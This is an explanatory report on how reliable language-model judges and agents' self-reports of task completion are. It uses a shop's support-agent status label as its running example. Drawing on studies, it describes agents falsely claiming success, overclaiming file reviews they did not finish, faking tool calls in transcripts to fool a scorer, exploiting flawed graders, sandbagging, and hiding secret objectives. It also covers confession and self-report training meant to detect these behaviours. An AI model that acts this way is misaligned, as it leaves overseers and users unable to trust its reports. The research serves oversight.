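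Yeadon and colleagues found an even larger gap between stability and agreement with people. DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings of the essay scripts correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 between runs, but their correlation with the human ranking averaged only 0.15, or −0.03 when the model had the marking guidance. Averaging the marks of five different models did not help, giving correlations of 0.09 and −0.04. The human markers' rankings barely correlated with each other, at 0.05 on average, so the model's low correlation with them is weak evidence that it was wrong, though it does show that a stable ranking need not match human ones. On the school and textbook questions, which have clear right answers, the same model's marks correlated with human marks at 0.72 even when it was not given a solution.

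Repeated agreement can also hide an ambiguity in the instructions. In three of the bar-exam answers that Akarajaradwong and colleagues used, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The grading rules did not cover this case. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. Of 26 models, 22 gave scores close to or above those of the two more generous examiners, and none consistently graded as strictly as the first. Rerunning a model, or using a different one, would have made it look settled how to grade these answers. The same could happen with `complete` if the shop has not defined it.

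### What this implies for self-labels

In all these studies, models judged text that researchers supplied, such as essays, exam answers or other models' replies, rather than conversations they were taking part in, so the percentages are not estimates for `task_status` or `user_state`. The causes of variation still apply, because the same software and servers produce self-labels. The physics results suggest that a label based on an explicit fact, such as `order_state: "draft"`, will be more repeatable than one based on an overall impression of the customer's mood. Krzemińska and colleagues' finding that few call-centre metrics were reliable is consistent with this.

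Rerunning a self-label also doesn't correct bias caused by the transcript, because every run starts from the same one. Here, the agent has already told the customer that the replacement is on its way. If that sentence leads the model to answer `complete`, it can do so every time. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured is a bias of this kind, and repeated runs in the original conversation will share it. Asking in a fresh conversation changes the condition that causes the bias. Xu and colleagues' results on option order also support changing the conditions between runs, since averaging over different orders helped much more than repeating one order.

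*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests models on identical copies of an item and, separately, on versions with a different layout, wording or length. In tests of four models on small samples from four benchmarks, no model was reliable throughout. On two of the benchmarks, the models did worst on average when only the layout had changed, a weakness that identical repeats could not have revealed.

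### How many runs a use needs

One run per ticket is usually enough to count the tickets finished in a week, because random errors in opposite directions largely cancel out. A bias towards `complete` will still inflate the count.

Norman and colleagues recommend measuring repeatability with at least three runs at temperature 0 and response caching turned off. A cache returns the stored answer to a repeated request, so it would make any model look perfectly repeatable.

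For an averaged score, the ICC gives the number of runs needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R / (1 − R) × (1 − ICC) / ICC

With the ICC of 0.43 from the example above, a reliability of 0.9 takes 12 runs. Yagubyan's two judges would need 7 and 3.

Yagubyan measured how often the majority vote of a few runs matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, while reaching 90% agreement took 3 runs and reaching 95% took 11. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 were not enough to reach 95%. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. If repeated runs of the shop's model disagree on a ticket, looking up the order is cheaper and more informative than running the form another dozen times.

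A majority vote is also a poor rule when one mistake is much worse than the other. The shop could instead close a ticket only if all three runs return `complete`. If each run has a 30% chance of wrongly returning `complete` for an unfinished order, the chance that all three do so is 2.7%. If each run has a 95% chance of correctly returning `complete` for a finished order, the rule sends about 14% of finished tickets for an unnecessary check. These figures assume that errors are independent between runs. If something in the transcript causes the model to return `complete` every time, the rule gives no protection.

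### When the model version changes

Running an old version more times reveals little about how its replacement will behave. Sunkavalli compared pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays, and the average score changed in all five pairs.

| Change of model | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | fell |
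| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | fell slightly |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | no clear change |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its pupils' marks fall sharply, even if their writing had not changed. The newer version also agreed less with the human marks, so an upgrade is not necessarily an improvement for a particular form. Developers may not know about a change, because some model names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a new version. The shop should use a fixed version where the provider offers one.

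Sunkavalli suggests detecting such shifts by scoring the same essays with both versions. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, while detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. The shop would probably need more tickets than that, because a label carries less information than a score out of 1,000. If an update changes one label in ten, only about two labels in a set of 20 tickets will change.

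The shop should also rerun the old version, as Yorke did for each set of instructions, to see how many labels change without an update. Suppose that out of 200 saved tickets, 10 labels change when the shop reruns the old version and 30 change when it switches to the new one. The extra 20 are probably due to the update. If the shop saved each order's true state along with the ticket, it can also check whether the new labels are right more often than the old ones.

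## Judging task progress and completion

A field such as `task_status` looks like one question, but a model can make four different judgements about how its work is going.

| Judgement | In the shop's case | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What is done now | Is the replacement order submitted? | The order's current state |
| Whether the last step helped | Did the call to the ordering tool change anything? | The state before and after the call |
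| Whether the task will succeed | Will a lamp reach the right office? | The final outcome |
| Whether it did succeed | Did the agent do what the customer asked? | The state after the agent stops |

A model can be right about one of these and wrong about another. For example, the shop's agent might correctly predict that it will submit the order but wrongly report that it already has. A bad forecast leads the agent to waste time on a ticket it can't resolve, whereas a false report of success closes a ticket that still needs work.

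### An agent that judges itself as it works

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected all four judgements from the models performing the tasks. Eight recent models, including gpt-6.1-terra and claude-sonnet-5-5, each attempted the same 100 household tasks in a simulator, such as finding and eating bread. In every round, the model received a picture and a text description of the objects in view, gave its judgements with a confidence for each, and chose an action. The simulator's records supplied the ground truth. About half of the runs also included a deliberate failure. For example, the agent might drop what it was holding without receiving an error message.

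Late in a task, all eight models overestimated how much they had finished, by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points. The researchers suggest that progress gets harder to judge as work proceeds. At the start, "nothing is done yet" is usually correct, but later the model has to check which conditions it has met and whether the earlier ones still hold.

Forecasts of the final outcome moved the other way, starting close to complete success and falling towards the actual result as the work went on. But even the review after the last action, with the whole history available, generally overstated what the agent had achieved.

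The models were fairly good at recognising when the last step had made real progress. They typically erred by reporting progress when nothing had changed, or by failing to notice that something already achieved had been lost. In one run, the task was to wash and then eat bread. The agent picked up an eggplant, ate it, and reported progress both times, with confidences of 99% and 96%. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 71.3% of gpt-6-luna's false progress reports. For gpt-6.1-terra, the more common mistake (53.6%) was to count an action on a relevant object as progress before the task's conditions were met. These percentages are approximate because one of the tested models classified the errors, using the researchers' criteria.

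Lost progress was hard to detect for a similar reason. After one agent dropped its bread, the model inferred from the empty hand that the agent had eaten the bread, although it was visible on the floor and the agent was just as hungry as before. In another run, DeepSeek's agent dropped a mop it needed, and the model reported "no change" with 99% confidence.

These errors also affected the forecasts. When a model falsely reported progress and revised its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

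The confidence values still carried some information. For the final review, they separated correct reports from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model. For the last step, the range was 0.53 to 0.83, with Gemini lowest. Recalibration cut the ECE of Gemini's last-step judgements from 0.20 to 0.0003, but only by moving every confidence value into a narrow band around the model's average accuracy.

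### Predicting whether a code change will work

Models are also overconfident when a fresh copy judges their work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software issues that typically require changes to several files. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success. It could read the project's files but not run the tests.

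The researchers asked for this estimate before, during and after the attempt. Beforehand, they gave the judge only the issue and the project. During the attempt, they gave it the work so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, they gave it the finished patch. In another version, the judge had to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
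|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted success, after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after the attempt | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after a bug search | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, after the attempt | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, after a bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

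All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after it, although they had seen less. On a task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the judge first gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know an exact internal name that it had no way to look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the judge raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The researchers suspect that a plausible patch anchors the judge. But each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks, so the AUROC figures are imprecise. GPT's 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that seeing the patch does harm, though it also gives no sign that seeing it helps.

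The doubts that models developed during a task mostly did not predict failure. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% to 17%, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. The estimates fell for successful and failed attempts alike, and Claude's fell slightly further on the successful ones. Software that stopped an agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped attempts that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work progressed.

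The judge was a fresh copy, so these results can't be due to leniency caused by a patch's position in the model's own conversation. A general preference for its own work doesn't explain them either. In a small 25-task test, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both were overconfident throughout.

The three models are about a year old and failed most of these tasks. A model that habitually predicts 75% would look much better calibrated on tasks that agents usually complete, so the size of the gap between predicted and actual success doesn't generalize to easier tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* provides better evidence on current models, which still tend to be overconfident.

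### Asking for bugs

The bug-search prompt told the reviewer that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving a number. In one case, a failing patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change sensible and gave it 85%. The bug-searching reviewer followed the data further, saw that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output, and gave it 25%.

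Calibration improved for all three models, but a judge can improve its calibration either by lowering every estimate, which helps whenever most attempts fail, or by lowering its estimates for failed attempts more. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 on failed ones, so the bug search lowered its estimates overall without better separating successes from failures. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary estimates reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Since the AUROC of those ordinary estimates was only 0.58, the scaled estimates must mostly be close to the overall success rate of 35%.

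The bug search may have added information for the other two models. Gemini's estimates fell more on failures (18 points) than on successes (5), as did Claude's (16 and 8), though neither difference is significant. The search also more than doubled the cost of a judgement, from $0.23 to $0.52.

A developer who has recorded past outcomes can get better calibration from a formula that takes almost no compute. The bug search is more useful to someone who has no such record, or who finds that it separates good work from bad on their own tasks.

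Asking several models and trusting their agreement would have been worse than either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those predictions were correct. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

### Will the task fit its budget?

Agents often work under a limit on tokens, time or money, so a forecast of success may depend on how much more the task will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of forecast in *BAGEN* with five models in four settings, including software issues, web-style research questions and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent working without a limit, then replayed the run turn by turn to the same model, which had to give a range for how much more the task would need or declare it impossible within the budget.

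For runs that succeeded, the score rewards a range that is both correct and narrow. If R is the amount the agent really went on to use:

score = 1 − (upper − lower) / R, if R lies in the range, and 0 if it doesn't

Ranges wider than R also score 0. If an agent needed another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6, and a forecast of 500 to 900 scores 0 because it doesn't include 1,000.

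On the software issues, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (71.9%), but its range contained the true cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved fewer (57.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost most often (44.3%). Across all 20 pairings of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it.

They were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of the warnings came in the last fifth. Ending each run at the first "impossible" cut the tokens spent on failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model, and lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The models' judgement that a task is impossible is therefore more useful than their judgement that it is feasible, because they tend to call a task impossible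 only late in a run and are seldom wrong when they do.

Training improved yes-or-no judgements more than estimates of the amount required. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy in judging whether a puzzle could still be solved within its budget. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true amount rose from 10.5% to only 47%, even after a further stage of training.

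### Success reported after failure

Unlike a forecast, a report about finished work concerns facts that already exist, so uncertainty about the future can't explain its errors. A false success is an agent's report that a task is complete when the state of the environment shows it is not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in two collections of recorded runs.

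| Setting | Share of failures reported as success | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail support | 45–48% | Only the agent can change the records |
| Telecom support | 3% | The simulated customer can also check and act |
| Personal apps such as email and payments | 75.8% | Only failures with an explicit status count |

The support runs come from τ²-bench, and these percentages are shares of failed runs. Most of the support runs succeeded, and false successes made up 616 of all 9,876, or about 6%. As a share of failures, false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's long reasoning didn't prevent them. In the runs that Advani inspected, the reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

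The low telecom figure suggests that false reports of success are less likely when a second party can see the real state. But this evidence comes from one domain with only 15 false successes, and telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways.

The personal-app runs come from AppWorld, where an agent ends by writing `success` or `fail` to a database, much like the shop's form. The 75.8% figure is unusually selective because it covers only two agent designs that sometimes reported failure and excludes runs that ended without a status. It also comes from models as old as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

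Results from newer models are inconclusive because the rate of false success claims depends so much on the setup. In *CodeActionBench*, the Astra system claimed success on 15.0% of its failed robot tasks, and two systems built on Claude Opus did so on 34.2% and 26.8%. *RUIBench* (2026), another test of robot control, reports rates of 82.1% for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and 70.9% for OpenAI's, Codex.

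*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from real software development that shows how such a report comes about.

1. A developer reports that a program fails because its database tables are missing.
2. The agent adds code to create the tables when the program starts.
3. The agent reports that the tables will now exist before anything needs them.
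4. The developer restarts the server and sees the same errors.
5. The agent looks again and finds that its new code discards every database command, because each one begins with a comment.

The agent had changed the code, and the change looked right, but the agent reported what the change was intended to do. The researchers sampled 435 work reports from sessions like this and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

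### Misleading accounts of the work itself

An agent may also misreport what it did, even though it could check this in its own context. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context. The researchers then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered even if the agent had seen only one line unique to it.

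In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in one of these two ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading.

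Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The tasks were built to require thorough reading, so these rates won't apply to a short exchange about a lamp. The shop's agent could still falsely claim, for instance, that it had checked the delivery address.

According to Smyth and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that models cheated more on its hardest agent tasks, and that agents in some cases fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. One possible reason is that the effort an agent saves by falsely claiming success grows with the difficulty of the task.

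### Why a second model may not notice

One safeguard is to have another model read the transcript. Advani tested this on the customer-service runs with five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five prompts. The highest AUROC for distinguishing false successes from real ones was only 0.640, which Sonnet achieved when the agent's closing message was missing. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not help.

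The agent's tone influenced the judges' scores. Advani compared failed runs that ended in a confident claim of success with failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. Although both groups had failed, the three judges tested this way rated the confident runs as more complete, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The personal-app runs gave the judges no closing message to trust, only a list of calls to the apps. The judges did no better, with a best AUROC of 0.54, because they took a long and busy list as a sign of success. In many of the false successes, the agent only looked things up and changed nothing. Reminding GPT-4o that reading data cannot complete a task that requires a change raised its AUROC from 0.394 to 0.537, which is still close to guessing.

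Advani found that much simpler classifiers, trained on word patterns in runs with known outcomes, did better than the judges. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks they had not seen. When they flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, they caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flags were false alarms, and the AUROC dropped to about 0.7 or below when classifiers trained on airline support were tested on retail support, or the reverse. They had learned the phrases that accompany failure in one business, so a company would need to train them on its own support tickets.

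The 0.65 ceiling applies to these older judges, not to every model that reads a transcript. Yang, He and colleagues had the newer GPT-6 Astra pick out each claim in a coding agent's report and compare it with the record of the work. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. Checking a report against the record is easier than judging whether the task succeeded, because the record usually contains the answer. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge that saw only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

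A judge can also be too cautious. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, had claude-sonnet-5 read transcripts in which agents copied or deleted files in a storage system. When the system ran normally, the model accepted no failed run, but withheld approval from 20 of 33 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions. For most of the deletions, it gave no usable verdict. The model had only the transcript to judge from, and a transcript often can't show whether a change has reached every server.

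### Plausible text in place of a checked state

In each of these errors, the model bases its label on text or an image that usually accompanies success, and nothing in the process requires a check of the actual outcome. A reviewer sees a sensible patch and predicts that the tests will pass. An agent with an empty hand concludes that the meal is finished. A judge reads "successfully updated" and marks the booking as changed.

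Often nobody does look. In *RUIBench*, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false completion claims without another observation, and Codex 92.1%.

But checking is not enough if the agent checks the wrong thing. Orzechowski and colleagues examined 21 false reports of a completed file copy, and in 20 of them the agent had checked something first. In six cases the agent found nothing at the destination but reported success anyway. In five it had confirmed only that the system accepted the transfer request. In four it had mistaken a folder's total size for the file's size. Most of the others involved a copy that arrived after the deadline.

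A correct check can also go out of date. In one experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer systems, a hidden process broke a database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved because a test write had succeeded before the fault returned. When the fault stayed fixed, all 17 runs of the same task ended in a correct report.

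### When the label has to rest on a check

The alternative is to accept `complete` only if a test result or a database record supports it. Orzechowski and colleagues compared several ways of deciding whether a task was complete, using the same recorded runs of seven models. For the ground truth, a separate program read the state of the storage system every three seconds until each task's 30-second deadline.

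| Basis for accepting the task as complete | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from the system | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Checking the real state once nearly eliminated the errors for copies but missed more than half of the failed deletions. A file can disappear from one place while its data remains in another, so the timing and scope of the check matter as much as its independence from the agent.

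The researchers then ran new tasks in which the program's readings determined whether a task was complete. If the file had not arrived, the software either waited or sent the agent back with the correct destination. Of 112 copying tasks, half of them with an artificial delay, 109 ended in an accepted completion and three were labelled "unverified". Later readings contradicted none of the 109, partly because they tested the same condition. That condition only compared the file's size with the expected size, so a corrupted file of the right size would have passed. For the two Claude models whose charges the researchers recorded, the arrangement added 5% to 17% to the cost.

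Telling the agent the exact condition in advance also helped, but it improved the work much more than it improved how honestly agents reported the remaining failures. In a separate comparison, it reduced the number of failed copies from 23 to 8 out of 56. The agents still reported six of those eight as complete.

The shop could build such a check into its form by asking for the evidence before the label:

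```json
{
  "evidence": {
    "order_id": "R-1042",
    "field": "order_state",
    "value": "submitted"
  },
  "task_status": "complete"
}
```

None of these experiments tested a citation field by itself, and asking for a citation doesn't make the answer true. The model can copy the wrong order number, or write "submitted" because that fits with `complete`. But the claim is now specific enough for a program to check. The shop's software looks up R-1042, confirms that it is the replacement for this customer's lamp, and compares the stored value with the one in the form. Here it finds `draft`, so it rejects `complete` and returns the real value to the agent, which can then submit the order.

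The lookup has to happen after the agent's last action, as the repeatedly broken database shows, and it has to check the database rather than the transcript. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident, analysed by METR, in which agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. An ordinary support agent has little reason to alter its transcript, but a direct lookup doesn't depend on the transcript being accurate.

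With this check in place, the model no longer decides whether the order has gone through, and the label mainly triggers the check. Other parts of the task can't be checked against a record. For example, the database can confirm that the order is going to one of the customer's two offices, but not that the customer meant that office.

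## Leniency toward the model's own actions and training for honest reports

When the shop can't answer a question from its records, it still needs a model to judge whether the agent did the right thing. Asking the agent itself in the same conversation takes the least computation, because the software can reuse what it has already computed and stored for the transcript. But the agent's answer may then be skewed by self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

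### The same patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old. They placed the action to be rated in a user message in a fresh context, in the assistant's previous message, or in the same response as the rating.

The test of code correctness used software issues that an older model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, AUROC fell from 0.99 in a fresh context to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn. Given one passing and one failing patch, GPT-5 ranked the failing one higher about 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively.

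Ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so the two groups moved closer together. A higher cut-off would have corrected a uniform rise, but it can't restore the gap between the groups.

The bias also affected judgements of risk. In one setting, it made models five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such extreme reversals were uncommon, but they were 5 to 10 times as frequent as reversals in the other direction.

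Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. In fresh contexts, the researchers told each model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings under these conditions were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The experiment did not test whether saying "another model wrote this" in the original conversation would remove the leniency.

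Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more hidden reasoning when it rated harmful code didn't consistently reduce the bias either. It weakened in some cases, and the researchers think this may be because the reasoning puts more distance between the model's action and its rating.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that visible reasoning can also make a judge lenient. A model accepted answers at about the same rate whether it judged its own answer straight after writing it or acted as an outside judge with the reasoning in view. Hiding the reasoning changed the verdicts much more. Visible reasoning can't explain all of Khullar and colleagues' results, because the bias remained when they removed the reasoning. But the finding suggests that a team that uses a fresh copy of the model as the judge should consider showing it the agent's actions and tool results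 without the agent's reasoning.

### Why saved examples hide the bias

Developers often test a self-check on a fixed set of examples, which usually come from people or other models. Khullar and colleagues compared two raters of GPT-5's patches to see what such a test would miss:

| Rater | Patch in an earlier assistant turn | Patch in the same turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, which wrote the patches | 0.92 | 0.89 |
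| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The figures are AUROCs. The researchers also compared many other pairs of models, and the ratings rose most where the rater had written the patch. This makes it less likely that the difference arises only because Claude is a better judge of code.

Suppose a developer tests a self-check on another model's patches, and failing patches score about 3 while passing ones score about 8. A cut-off of 6 looks safe. But in live use the model rates its own patches, its failing ones score about 5, and many more of them clear the cut-off. Tests on saved examples can sometimes reveal this bias. In simulated computer tasks such as handling scam emails, models also underrated the risk of actions that came from outside but appeared in their own turn.

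### Leniency is not a preference for one's own style

Earlier research found that models favour their own writing over other models' writing. One explanation for this self-preference is familiarity, since a model assigns high probability to the text it writes. Researchers measure self-preference by comparing ratings of different texts, whereas self-attribution bias concerns the same text in different positions. If GPT-5 preferred its own style, it would also favour its own patches in a fresh context, but it showed little sign of doing so.

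A model's preference for its own work can also be smaller than the differences in strictness between models. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three AI agents each reviewed 117 research papers that the agents had produced. The average scores of the strictest and most lenient reviewers differed by 2.8 points. Kimi Code was the most lenient reviewer of every agent's papers, but it did not give its own papers its highest scores. Sending transcripts to a different model may therefore avoid leniency towards the agent's own work, but the scores will still depend on how strict the new model is in general.

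Asking the same model in a new conversation avoids that change. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that reviewing work in a new conversation was better than reviewing it twice in the original one, although the two conditions also differed in the language of the review. A model reviewing in a new conversation can still be overconfident, as Kaddour and colleagues found with code.

### How a confession works

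OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that keeps the question in the original conversation and trains the model to answer it honestly. The method is based on reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score, called a reward.

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message asks for a report on that answer, the confession.
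3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed. For each one, it judges whether the answer complied and explains why. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses nothing by admitting a violation.

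For the lamp order, a confession might look like this:

```json
{
  "instructions": [
    {
      "instruction": "Replace the broken lamp",
      "complied": false,
      "evidence": "The order record still shows a draft"
    },
    {
      "instruction": "Send it to the customer's office",
      "complied": null,
      "evidence": "The account lists two offices"
    }
  ],
  "judgement_calls": ["Chose an office without asking"]
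}
```

This is a more detailed self-label than `task_status`, with one judgement for each instruction.

A model could in principle also learn to deceive the confession's grader. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why they expect honesty to be easier. If a model can solve a coding task properly 10% of the time but trick the task's grader 50% of the time, training will favour the trick. Once the model has cheated, however, it can easily show how. If the confession's grader believes a false denial 50% of the time and a true confession more often than that, confessing earns the higher reward. The argument is weaker for subtle violations, where the grader may not notice that anything is missing from the confession.

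OpenAI tested the idea with a grader that was bad at counting words. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences whether or not the number was right, and the grader became worse at spotting violations. The same grader scored the confessions, yet the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its violations. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, says they did not repeat this training without the confession reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement that reward caused.

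### How many violations go unreported?

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting a flawed grader. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations:

0.044 = P(violation) × P(no confession, given a violation)

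The model hid or missed a violation in 4.4% of all cases. If it misbehaved in half the cases, it hid or missed 8.8% of its violations. If it misbehaved in only a tenth of them, it hid or missed 44%. The tests were meant to produce violations, so the true rate is probably closer to 8.8%, but it can't be determined from the 4.4% figure alone.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When bad behaviour had occurred, the trained model was more likely to mark an instruction as failed because of it, and less likely to express uncertainty. Some confessions mentioned the behaviour only outside the `complied` field, for example under uncertainties, so software that reads only that field would miss those admissions.

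Results varied between tests. On one test for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), confessions appeared to get worse, though most of the apparent misses were borderline. In these, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would block its deployment. Questions on a form about what an agent did may therefore get better answers than questions about why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody asked about.

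A model can also confess to bad behaviour that did not occur. In such cases, the untrained model usually said that the behaviour had not occurred or didn't mention it. Training changed this little, although Wu reports that false admissions rose slightly on certain tests.

Other models make false confessions much more often. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an invented confession whose details came largely from the question. A form with the question "which rule did you break?" could have the same effect, so it should allow the answer "none".

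### More honest or more thorough?

OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed violations to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Wu adds that the researchers found no deliberate omissions before confession training either. If so, the training can't have improved these results by reducing concealment.

Wu accepts that the improvement may instead come from more thorough confessions, or from a greater readiness to say yes. The grader used in training tended to prefer longer confessions, and a longer confession gives a later judge more sentences that could be read as an admission. But the later judge had different instructions, which asked about one specific behaviour, so the model had not simply learned to satisfy the training grader. Wu also doesn't rule out that honesty improved, and argues that trying harder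 to find the right answer is close to honesty for most purposes.

If the shop's agent took "replacement created" to mean that the order had gone through, it isn't hiding anything. Training it to be candid would not change its answer, but training it to compare each instruction with the record might.

### Admitting mistakes in order to reveal hidden goals

Self-report fine-tuning is a simpler method that does target concealment. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In each one, the assistant gives a right or wrong answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The training covered both the first answer and the honest reply, so the model learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

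The researchers then gave the model longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns. In some runs, the system prompt contained a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, an agent booking flights had to choose American Airlines even though it was far more expensive. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals. Before fine-tuning, it always denied having any. After fine-tuning, its answers identified the runs that had a hidden objective with an F1 score of 0.98, and it falsely admitted to one in 0–1% of the runs that had none. When questioned further, it revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

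The benefit depended on the model learning to admit mistakes it would make itself. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers in the context and trained only the admissions, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and follow-up questions recovered no details on any of the four. One explanation is that the model already admitted such mistakes almost every time, so this training had little dishonesty to correct.

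Another experiment used difficult questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted what it seemed to believe, removed most of the benefit. Training it to call them true restored much of it. The method therefore teaches a model to report what it believes, and an agent that mistakenly believes the lamp is on its way will still report `complete`.

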